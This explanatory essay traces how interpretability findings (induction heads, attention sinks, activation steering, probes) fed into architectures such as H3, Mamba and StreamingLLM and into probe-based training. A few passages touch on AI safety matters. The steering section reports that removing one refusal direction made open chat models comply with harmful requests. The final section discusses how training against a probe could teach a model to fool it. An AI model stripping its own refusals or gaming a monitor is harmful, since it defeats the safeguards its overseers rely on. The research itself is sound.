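Both Flourish and Astera put much of their effort into the kind of knowledge that Byrnes would prefer to see last. Flourish will study cortical columns. The research questions in Astera's *Neuro-AI* include how an agent learns continuously, how it works out which actions earned a reward, and what engineers can learn about learning from little data from the structure of the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. They do not include how a brain decides what to find rewarding. Astera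 also intends to share its work openly, so if it finds a powerful learning algorithm in the cortex, other AI developers will be able to use it too.

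## From induction heads to new language-model architectures

Flourish and Astera still have to turn findings about brains into working software. Interpretability findings take less work to convert, and the induction head is the one most often credited with improving capabilities. By the end of 2023, the designers of three new architectures, H3, Hyena and Mamba, had used induction heads to motivate or test their designs. Related designs now make up much of some large language models, but it is harder to say whether research on induction heads influenced those models.

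### Two attention heads that copy a pattern

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C D A. If the text is repeating itself, the next token will be B. A Transformer can predict this with two attention heads in different layers. At every position, the first head copies in a label for the previous token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Label from the first head | – | A | B | C | D |

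At the final A, the second head, called the induction head, compares the current token with these labels. It finds a match at position 2, where the label is A and the token is B, and copies B to its output, which makes the model more likely to predict B. An induction head needs labels from an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer model cannot form one.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more probable.

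### Do induction heads explain learning from context?

Language models predict the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. This is called *in-context learning*, and it requires no change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss that uses natural logarithms) to about 0.4, where it stayed. Lowering the loss by 0.4 nats lowers perplexity by about a third. Induction heads formed in the same period, and one-layer models showed neither change.

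The models' mistakes also fit the explanation. During this period, models got better at completing "Dursleys" where it recurs in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two experiments went beyond correlation. In the first, Olsson and colleagues mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it,

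kⱼ ← s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" does the first head's job, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In the second experiment, removing the induction heads from small models made of attention layers alone eliminated almost all their in-context learning.

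They did not run ablations on their largest models, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational. The models might have been learning something more general at that point, such as how to combine layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported ablations on somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance at learning artificial sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This supports the original claim for one kind of task, but not for everything a large model learns from its context.

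If a skill this simple accounts for much of in-context learning, someone designing an architecture can test for it in minutes on a tiny model before paying to train a big one.

### A fixed-size memory instead of attention

Attention is costly in generation as well as in training. To produce each new token, a Transformer must keep the keys and values of all the earlier ones in memory and go through them again. A *state space model* instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, called the state:

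hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B and C. If the state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, then an input of 1 followed by zeros produces the outputs 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Processing the next token takes the same amount of computation whether the text so far has a hundred tokens or a million. The equations come from control engineering, where they describe physical systems that change over time.

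Computing the states one after another would make training slow, but there is a shortcut. Written out in full, the output is

yₜ = CB xₜ + CAB xₜ₋₁ + CA²B xₜ₋₂ + …

which is a convolution, with one fixed filter as long as the text. An old algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, computes it in roughly N log N steps for N tokens, where attention needs about N². For a million tokens, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, if one ignores the constants.

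The shortcut works only because A, B and C are the same for every token. This means that a name that will matter three pages later enters the state and fades from it by the same rule as a filler word.

### H3 and its two diagnostic tests

By late 2022 state space models did very well on audio and time series, but they were still several points of perplexity behind Transformers on language. Fu and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tests. In the *induction task*, the model receives a string that ends with a special marker and must recall what followed the marker the first time it appeared. For "a b \* f g h \*", with the asterisk as the marker, the answer is f. In *associative recall*, the string lists pairs of letters and numbers and ends with one of the letters, and the model must recall the number paired with it. For "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2.

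They gave both tests to two-layer models, and separately trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on web text:

| Model | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

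Fu and colleagues concluded from the test scores of two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, that such models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare tokens at different places in the text. The two tests are at best a rough guide to how well a model predicts real text, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but was better at that task.

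H3 has a part for each missing ability. It computes q, k and v from the tokens, as attention does, and combines them as

y = q ⊙ Diag( Shift(k) ⊙ v )

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. *Shift* and *Diag* are both state space models. The matrix A in Shift moves every entry of the state down one place, so the state is an ordered record of the last few tokens. Diag can hold on to a piece of information for the rest of the text.

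In the string "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", one part of the layer handles the letter a. When the 2 arrives, Shift outputs the signal from one step earlier, indicating that the previous token was a. Multiplying this signal by v stores the 2 in Diag's memory. The signal is zero for 4, 3 and 1, so Diag stores nothing else. At the final a, q switches on and the layer outputs the stored 2.

This is close to what a pair of attention heads does in induction. Shift supplies the label for the previous token, and the multiplication by q finds the match. Shift also changes the keys much as the smeared-key experiment did. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch how two attention layers could solve associative recall. They say the construction of Olsson and colleagues inspired the sketch, and they note that the first layer's attention pattern approximates H3's shift matrix. They also say that research on the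 mechanisms of Transformers informed both H3's design and their choice of tests. But the multiplications came from linear attention, and H3 could compete on speed only because Fu and colleagues also wrote a faster convolution routine for graphics chips.

### Hyena and Mamba

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, turned H3's tests into a method. They made associative recall harder, with longer strings and larger vocabularies, and added tasks such as counting and arithmetic. Their layer, Hyena, alternates long convolutions with multiplications by signals computed from the text:

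zₜ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = xₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ · (h⁽ⁿ⁾ ∗ z⁽ⁿ⁾)ₜ

The asterisk stands for convolution with a learned filter h⁽ⁿ⁾, and z⁽¹⁾ corresponds to v. H3 is the case with two such steps and a particular kind of filter. On strings of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right item 97.2% of the time and H3 0.6%. At about 350 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. The architectures also ranked in the same order on the small tasks as on real text, which surprised the researchers.

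The most quoted acknowledgement in this story comes from the post announcing Hyena. Poli and colleagues write that the work "would not have been possible without" eight earlier pieces of research, including the induction heads paper, H3 and several designs for long convolutions. They also say the breakthrough came from scaling the problem down to small tasks, and they credit H3 with the groundwork.

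H3 and Hyena both kept the fixed filter. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that this was the real weakness, and that multiplying the outputs by other signals only partly made up for it. (Dao was also one of the two lead authors of H3.) Their remedy was to let each token decide how much it changes the state. In the simplest case, the update is

gₜ = σ(w · xₜ + b)

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the state is 5 and the next input is 9. If the input is filler, the model can set g to 0 and keep the 5. If it matters, the model can set g to 1 and store the 9. A model with g fixed at 0.5 would end up with 7 in both cases, which is neither. The full version, which Gu and Dao call *selection*, also computes B and C from the current token.

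Gu and Dao say that two small tasks guided them, induction and *selective copying*. Selective copying requires a model to reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore the randomly spaced filler between them. H3 scored 57.0% on this task, Hyena 30.1% and Mamba 99.8%. On induction, Mamba trained on strings of 256 tokens and remained perfect on strings of more than a million, whereas no other model worked on strings more than twice its training length. The induction result has limited generality because the task requires remembering only one token. A model with a fixed-size state will always fail to copy a long enough passage, because the passage will contain more than the state can hold.

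Selection caused much of Mamba's gain. In models of about 350 million parameters, perplexity was 10.93 without selection, 9.81 when only the size of the update depended on the token, and 8.71 with full selection. When Gu and Dao added selection to H3's layout, perplexity fell from 10.30 to 8.95, and in Mamba's layout it fell from 10.54 to 8.69. The choice between the two layouts made little difference by comparison.

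At 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba performed about as well on standard tests as Transformers twice its size, and Gu and Dao report that it generates text about five times as fast as a Transformer of similar size. Selection is an old idea. Gu and Dao prove that the gates of earlier recurrent networks are a special case of it, and mention previous attempts to build it into state space models. Those attempts struggled with speed, because a model whose update depends on the token can no longer use the convolution shortcut. Mamba gets around this without drawing on interpretability, by splitting the calculation so that a graphics chip can do many steps in parallel and by keeping the large intermediate states in the chip's fastest memory.

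### What the tests had missed

Also in December 2023, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, a group that included several of the people who developed H3 and Hyena, published a less favorable assessment of both in *Zoology*. They trained 17 language models on the same data and found that the best designs based on convolutions and multiplications were still up to 2.1 perplexity points worse than attention.

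To find the source of the gap, they picked out the tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text. For instance, if "Hakuna Matata" has already appeared in a text, the "Matata" in its second appearance counts. They excluded pairs of tokens that were common in the training data, since a model might have memorised them. Only 6.4% of tokens qualified, but on average these accounted for 82% of the gap.

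At about 360 million parameters, H3's loss on the recall tokens was 1.57, compared with 0.69 for attention. Those tokens were 6.4% of the total, so the difference of 0.88 adds about 0.056 to H3's average loss. H3's average loss was 0.09 higher than attention's, so recall explains roughly two-thirds of the gap. For Hyena at the same size, it explains almost all of it. An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

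H3 had scored 99.8% on associative recall, so the test must have been too easy. Each string had only one question, always in the same place, and the vocabulary was tiny. Real text requires many recalls at unpredictable distances, with tens of thousands of possible tokens. Arora and colleagues prove that when the task includes many questions, designs like H3 and Hyena need a wider network to solve it as the text gets longer, while attention does not. Adding attention only where a pair of tokens was repeated closed 97.4% of the gap with full attention.

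Interpretability researchers had therefore identified an ability that mattered, but the first designers to act on this finding had tested for too simple a version of it. *Zoology* did not include Mamba, whose updates depend on the input, so the 82% figure does not apply to Mamba.

### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

These results suggest a compromise in which most layers need less computation than attention, and some attention layers remain for recall. Fu and colleagues had already tried this with a model of two attention layers and ten H3 layers, which reached a perplexity of 19.6, a point better than attention alone. Together AI, a company that had provided computing power for both H3 and Hyena, later built a model called StripedHyena by grafting together parts of Hyena and the Transformer.

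Bigger developers have since released hybrids too. *The Key Handoff* (2026), a study of how such models retrieve information, cites NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, a family of models that combines Mamba layers with attention. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) cites Jamba-1.5, which also mixes Mamba and Transformer layers, and MiniMax-01 and Kimi Linear, which use forms of linear attention. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites Zamba, Jet-Nemotron and a third version of Mamba.

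Linear attention and Mamba have different histories but have become hard to tell apart. Linear attention stores each key and value in a running total, a matrix S that the model later multiplies by a query to get the value back:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Mamba's second version, which *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes in detail, does nearly the same, except that the old state first shrinks by a factor aₜ that depends on the current token:

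Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed another improvement to linear attention. In their version, the model first looks up what the memory already returns for a key, and then stores only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The term in brackets is a prediction error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule for animal learning, although engineers had used the same correction since 1960. *Gated DeltaNet* combines the correction with the shrinking factor, and is the basis of another of the hybrids that *Taylor-Calibrate* cites.

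The hybrids' names often show that they build on Mamba. NVIDIA, for example, calls Nemotron-H a family of "hybrid Mamba-Transformer models". But it is unclear whether the engineers behind these hybrids drew directly on the interpretability research on induction heads, or credited it. Outsiders also cannot tell how far the idea has spread among leading developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full designs of their strongest models.

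### How much credit does interpretability deserve?

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, was the LessWrong commenter who doubted that capability gains credited to interpretability had lasted. Chan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the induction heads paper, had also argued that such advances were very unlikely to improve the best models.

After reading the Mamba paper, Chan wrote that this argument seemed substantially weaker, and that H3 and its successors were the best evidence that interpretability has side effects on capabilities. Chan still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because people had studied how models perform toy tasks long before, and Gu and Dao had not used the measures of induction that Olsson and colleagues devised.

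The history of those toy tasks supports Chan's account of where they came from. Associative recall is much older than the 2016 paper from which Fu and colleagues took it. Arora and colleagues trace it to work by David Willshaw and colleagues in 1969 and John Hopfield in 1982. Both modeled how networks of neurons could store memories, so the task comes more from theories of the brain than from the study of Transformers. But Arora and colleagues also say that designers adopted it because earlier work, including that of Olsson and colleagues, had linked it to in-context learning. Interpretability research made a real contribution by giving designers a reason to take the old task seriously, though this is much less than designing an architecture.

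The evidence that builders used the induction-head finding is good for H3 but weaker for later architectures. Poli and colleagues based their tests on the finding, but mostly through H3. Gu and Dao used an induction task, but selective copying, a task that came from elsewhere, would have exposed the same weakness in fixed filters.

Chan was right to reconsider whether these architectures would survive. State space layers are now part of large models from major developers, which is more than most new architectures achieve. However, it is mainly the input-dependent update that has lasted, in combination with attention. The parts that Fu and colleagues designed to pass the induction test matter much less once a model also has some attention. Without attention, H3's perplexity was 3.0 points lower than that of Gated State Spaces. When each had two attention layers, the difference was 0.2 (19.6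 against 19.8), even though Gated State Spaces had scored barely above chance on the induction task. Fu and colleagues made this comparison at only one size, but it suggests that a hybrid can do nearly as well without the feature that owes most to interpretability.

Similar models would probably have appeared anyway. Linear attention dates from 2020, and Schlag and colleagues improved its memory a year before Olsson and colleagues published. "Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces" combined its layers with attention before H3, and gates that depend on the input were standard in recurrent networks. Long texts were also expensive for every company that ran a language model, so many groups were working on the problem. Interpretability research may have brought the result forward by some months, but there is little reason to think it did so by years.

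The best argument for a larger effect is that a good test speeds up every later attempt. Poli and colleagues could compare designs in minutes, and *Zoology* showed builders fairly precisely what they still needed attention for. But an old toy task could have served as that test as soon as anyone had a reason to try it. A group comparing Transformers with their rivals on real text, as Arora and colleagues did, might have found that reason without looking inside a model.

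## Using knowledge of a model's internals to run it better

H3's designers had to train a new model to benefit from research on induction heads, but engineers can apply some other findings to existing models. They can change what a model keeps in memory, skip part of its computation, or alter its activations while it runs. The best-documented case concerns tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry almost no information.

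### Why attention piles up on the first token

If sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ is the score for how well token j matches the current token i, an attention head gives token j the weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

A head's attention weights always sum to one, even when it has nothing useful to attend to. For example, an induction head that finds no earlier copy of the current token must still attend to some tokens.

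Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, heads above the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token of the text, whatever that token was. By the 4,096th token, the first one often still received more than half of a layer's attention. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens *attention sinks*. They suggested that the first token is the easiest one for heads to learn to use for attention they don't need elsewhere, because every later token can attend to it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a common account in which sinks do little harm because their value v is tiny, so a head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the computation.

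A chatbot that runs all day cannot keep the keys and values of every token. The simplest remedy, *window attention*, keeps only the most recent ones, so it eventually deletes the sink, and this causes harm. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 8 and each of 1,023 later tokens a score of 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the first token gets 2,981/4,004 of the attention, or 74%, and the others share 26%. When the first token is deleted, the others share all of the attention. Each then has about four times its former weight, so the head adds about four times as much irrelevant material. This happens in many heads and layers at once.

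Xiao and colleagues measured the result on a book of 65,000 tokens, using the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2:

| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model was useless with window attention, but keeping the text's first four tokens among the 1,024 in the window was enough to repair it. Replacing those four with line breaks worked nearly as well, so the model needed something in the opening positions, though the meaning of the text there hardly mattered.

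### What StreamingLLM does, and what it does not do

Xiao and colleagues turned this into a method called StreamingLLM, which needs no retraining. It always keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens. It fills the rest of the memory with those of the latest tokens, dropping the oldest of these as new ones arrive. It also numbers tokens by their place in memory instead of in the text, so position numbers never exceed those used in training.

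Keeping one initial token is usually not enough. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 11.88 with one, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. Xiao and colleagues think this is because the training texts did not all begin with the same token, so the model had learned to use several early positions.

With StreamingLLM, models of up to 70 billion parameters processed more than 4 million tokens at a stable perplexity. Ordinary attention failed on such long texts, and plain window attention was fast but useless. The only alternative that gave good results was to recompute the keys and values of the whole window for each new token, and StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast as that. For a window of L tokens, recomputing takes about L² comparisons per new token, while StreamingLLM takes about L.

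StreamingLLM keeps a long conversation from collapsing, but it does not let a model remember 4 million tokens. The model still forgets how the conversation began. In one test, Xiao and colleagues asked a model with room for 2,048 tokens about lines it had read earlier. It answered 85.8% of the questions correctly when the answer was 460 tokens back, 75.3% at 1,840 tokens, and none at 2,300, when the answer was no longer in memory. On questions about long stories, StreamingLLM scored 11.6 when it kept four sink tokens and the latest 3,496 tokens. A cruder method, which cut out the middle of the text and kept 1,750 tokens at each end, scored 18.7.

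NVIDIA, Intel and Hugging Face found the method useful enough to add to their software for running language models. Three years later, *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) still gives the same fix for models with a sliding window.

### Building the sink into the model

If models need somewhere to put spare attention, developers can provide it during training. Xiao and colleagues trained small models of 160 million parameters, one of them with the same learnable token at the start of every training text. That model reached a perplexity of 18.01 using only this token and the recent ones. An ordinary model reached 18.49 using one early token and the recent ones, and 18.05 using two early tokens.

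A programmer, Evan Miller, had suggested a neater solution in a blog post earlier in 2023, which was to add 1 to the denominator of the attention formula so that the weights could sum to less than one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a version in which each head learns its own number b:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

In the earlier example, setting b to 8 would have the same effect as the first token without storing any token. OpenAI compares the design to both Miller's idea and attention sinks. The design matters for these models because half of their layers can attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which no longer include the first one once the text is longer than that.

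The best evidence that the change helps comes from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi copied OpenAI's formula and tested it by ablation in a model with 32 billion parameters. With full attention in every layer, the model scored 57.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When most layers could attend to only 128 tokens, it scored 54.9%. Adding the learned sink to those layers raised the score to 58.3%, though it made no difference on a set of school mathematics problems. Xiaomi then used the design in a model with 309 billion parameters, where 39 of the 48 layers have the short window. This cuts the memory for keys and values nearly sixfold. The learned sink has therefore remained useful in a large model, unlike the part of H3 that owes most to interpretability.

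Another design removes the need for a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so a head with nothing to contribute can close its gate. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a 15-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and scores on a test of very long texts rose by more than 10 points. Su and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use such gates. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that Kimi K3, a model with a window of a million tokens, uses them too.

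But Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen team, were studying what gates contribute to attention, not trying to fix attention sinks. They compared more than 30 variants, and the best one also made the sinks disappear. They credit its better scores partly to an extra non-linear step unrelated to sinks.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested OpenAI's learned sink, found no clear or consistent improvement in perplexity, and left it out. In some heads, the first token remained the main sink even when the learned one was available. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports the same for OpenAI's own models. It suggests that heads may use the first token to add a constant signal as well as to absorb leftover attention. The learned sink can only absorb attention, because it has no value v attached.

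Researchers still disagree about what causes sinks. Rizwan and colleagues compared four small models and attributed sinks to the training objective rather than the architecture. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the effect in that one old model largely to a constant added to every query, and shows that setting this constant to zero greatly weakens the sink. Su and colleagues date the first practical uses of sinks to 2023, the main work on explaining them to 2024 and later, and systematic attempts to remove them to 2025. StreamingLLM needed only the simple explanation that spare attention has to go somewhere and goes to the start, and engineers were already using it before the detailed accounts appeared.

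### Skipping neurons that will stay silent

Between its attention layers, a Transformer has *feed-forward* layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. In older models these layers compute

h = max(0, W₁x)

y = W₂h

where x is the input, h the activity of the layer's neurons and y the output. The function max(0, ·) turns every negative number into zero. A neuron whose activity is zero adds nothing to y, so a computer that knew this in advance could skip that neuron's weights in both W₁ and W₂.

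Most neurons are inactive most of the time. In 2022, researchers at Google reported that on average only 3% of neurons were active for a given input in T5-Base, a modestly sized language model. They called this the lazy neuron phenomenon. The active neurons differ from one input to the next, so engineers cannot simply delete the inactive ones.

Zichang Liu and colleagues used this pattern in a 2023 system called Deja Vu. They trained small networks to predict, from the activations in one layer, which neurons and attention heads would matter slightly later in the model. The computer then loads only those. They found that a model could skip about 85% of these parts on average for a given input. On OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters, Deja Vu generated text more than six times as fast as the widely used Hugging Face version, with no loss of quality on their tests. It was also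 more than twice as fast as NVIDIA's optimised software, which is the fairer measure of what the prediction adds.

Companies usually serve many users at once, which reduces the gain because the computer must load every neuron that at least one user needs. If each of 32 conversations needed a random 5% of the neurons, together they would need 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Real conversations overlap more than that, but the gain still shrinks as the number of users grows. Many newer models also gain less because they replace max(0, ·) with smoother functions that rarely give exactly zero. Researchers at Apple showed that switching back to max(0, ·) could cut computation by up to two-thirds with little loss of quality, but this requires further training.

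Developers have mostly saved this computation by designing models that use only some of their parameters for each token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each feed-forward layer consists of many blocks, and a small trained component selects a few for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of the 128 blocks in each layer, so only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters are active per token. This approach is older than Deja Vu and does not depend on discovering which neurons are inactive.

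### Adding a direction to the activations

*Activation steering* changes what a model does without changing its weights. A researcher runs the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at some layer. The average difference is a direction v, which the researcher adds back whenever the model runs:

v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻)

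h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. In an early demonstration in 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues used the difference between GPT-2's activations for "Love" and "Hate" to change the tone of its writing.

Steering can also make a model's answers more truthful. Kenneth Li and colleagues found the attention heads whose activations best separated true statements from false ones, then shifted those activations in the direction associated with truth. This required only a few hundred examples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a small model, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. But there was a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer.

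Later work applies the method to reasoning. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that makes models go back and correct themselves more often, and others that adjust how long they reason. It also cites a study in which adding a single vector matched the reasoning performance of models whose weights had all been tuned by reinforcement learning. The study shows how small a change can be enough, but the vector came from training, so finding it didn't require understanding the model's reasoning.

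The obvious alternative to steering a model is to prompt it. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Potts and colleagues compared the two on a benchmark called AxBench, which tested how well each method made two of Google's Gemma models work a given concept into their answers. Prompting beat every steering method they tried, and ordinary fine-tuning came second. This is a narrow task, and steering has some advantages. Users can adjust its strength smoothly, and it can do things that a prompt usually cannot. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction behind refusals in each of 13 open chat models, and removing it made the models comply with harmful requests.

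### How common are such uses, and how large are the gains?

Zhang and colleagues list more than 200 papers that use knowledge of a model's internals to make it safer, more capable or more efficient. Such work is therefore common in research, but the list doesn't show how much of it companies use. They found the papers by searching for terms such as "circuit" and "neuron", so the list also gives little information about attempts that failed and went unpublished.

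Engineers can use many of the methods for faster inference with very little understanding of what a model's layers compute. Zhang and colleagues classify most of these methods as *magnitude analysis*, which means ranking parts of a model by some simple measure of size. One method compares each layer's input with its output and removes the layers that change their input least. Others skip tokens that contribute little to a chain of reasoning, or store the weights of less sensitive layers with fewer digits.

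A smaller group of methods depends on knowing what a part of the model does. Researchers have identified *retrieval heads*, attention heads that fetch information from far back in a text. DuoAttention, a 2024 system by Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, keeps the full text available to these heads and gives the other heads only sink tokens and recent tokens. It reduced memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 and made text generation up to 2.18 times as fast, with little loss of accuracy. The gains were smaller, up to 1.67 and 1.50, in models whose heads share keys and values, as those in most recent models do.

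Zhang and colleagues give no overall figure for how much these methods improve on simpler ones. They report that researchers have no agreed way to check whether a method has found the right component, and that changing even a few neurons can damage a model's general use of language. Their proposed evaluation scheme compares steering methods with one another and checks for side effects, but doesn't compare them with a well-written prompt.

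*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is more cautious. Its section on inference and training mostly describes what interpretability could do, such as showing which computations to skip or which abilities a smaller copy of a model lacks. Elsewhere it states that interpretability-based methods "do not currently outperform black-box baselines", which are methods that ignore a model's internals. The paper appeared in January 2025, the same month as AxBench, which reported a similar result for steering. StreamingLLM is an exception, since it matched the quality of the best alternative with a fraction of the computation.

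### Engineers seeking speed

Xiao and colleagues worked at MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA, and were funded by a joint MIT and IBM laboratory, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation. They wanted to deploy language models in long-running applications, as they state in the first line of their abstract. Two of them, Yuandong Tian and Beidi Chen, also helped develop Deja Vu, as did Tri Dao, who worked on H3 and Mamba. These researchers specialize in making models run fast, and they studied the models' internals because something was slow or broken.

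Xiao and colleagues used interpretability methods. They mapped where attention went, formed a hypothesis, and tested it by replacing the first tokens with line breaks. But research counts as understanding research because of its aim, and they aimed to build a working product. StreamingLLM is therefore good evidence that knowledge of a model's internals is useful, but not that safety or scientific research spills over into capabilities.

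Kevin Clark and colleagues came close to the same idea in 2019, in a scientific study of what the language model BERT had learned. They noticed that many of its attention heads attended mostly to the markers that separate sentences, and suggested that this was how a head did nothing when its particular job did not arise. That is most of the explanation Xiao and colleagues gave four years later. The 2019 finding did not lead directly to a faster system, perhaps because nobody was then trying to use BERT for very long conversations.

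The fix would also have come without Xiao and colleagues. They acknowledge that Chi Han and colleagues proposed a very similar attention pattern at about the same time, after studying why models fail on long texts. Miller had reached the same diagnosis while working on a different problem, the extreme activations that make models hard to compress.

By contrast, Turner, who works on AI alignment, and many others developed steering in the hope of controlling what models do. When researchers use it to improve reasoning scores, safety research contributes to capabilities in the way the LessWrong post on H3 warned about. The contribution looks small so far, because developers can usually get the same improvement from a better prompt or more training.

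## Using interpretability to shape training

Steering alters a finished model's activations while it runs. Researchers can also use what they read from activations to influence what a model learns during training, which makes interpretability part of how developers build models. Unlike the earlier cases, this raises the worry that training on a measurement may make it less reliable.

### From measurement to reward

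The usual instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the simplest probe computes

z = w · h + b

and reports a property, such as dishonesty, when z is above zero. A researcher fits w and b to labelled examples and leaves the network unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used such probes to study what the middle layers of networks represent, so the tool comes from understanding research.

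One way to train on a probe is to add its output to the loss. Gradient descent then calculates how each weight affects that output, which also gives precise information about how to fool the probe. The other way is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The probe supplies the score, but no gradient passes through it, so the model can only learn which outputs score well by trial and error.

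### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

Goodfire, a San Francisco interpretability company, used the second method to reduce *hallucinations*, false claims that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can easily check the answers. Checking a biography requires a person or a strong model with web search, and training needs a great many checks.

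Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, and with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, labelled a sample of Gemma's claims with the help of web search, and they fitted four probes to imitate its labels. The system works as follows:

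1. One probe marks each checkable claim in Gemma's answer.
2. Another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If that probability is high, Gemma chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable sentence.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma provides.

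During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text. The new model can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. For each doubtful claim, it wrote 32 candidate responses and inserted the best one into the answer. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from fixing individual claims, and 35 came from early corrections making the rest of the answer more accurate. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, achieved a reduction of around 31%. Much of the improvement therefore came from running probes alongside the model, which required no new training.

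The cost saving is clearer. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. They also ruled out some easy ways the model could have cheated. After training, it made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would count as a success. The researchers audited its judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

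### From tools to "intentional design"

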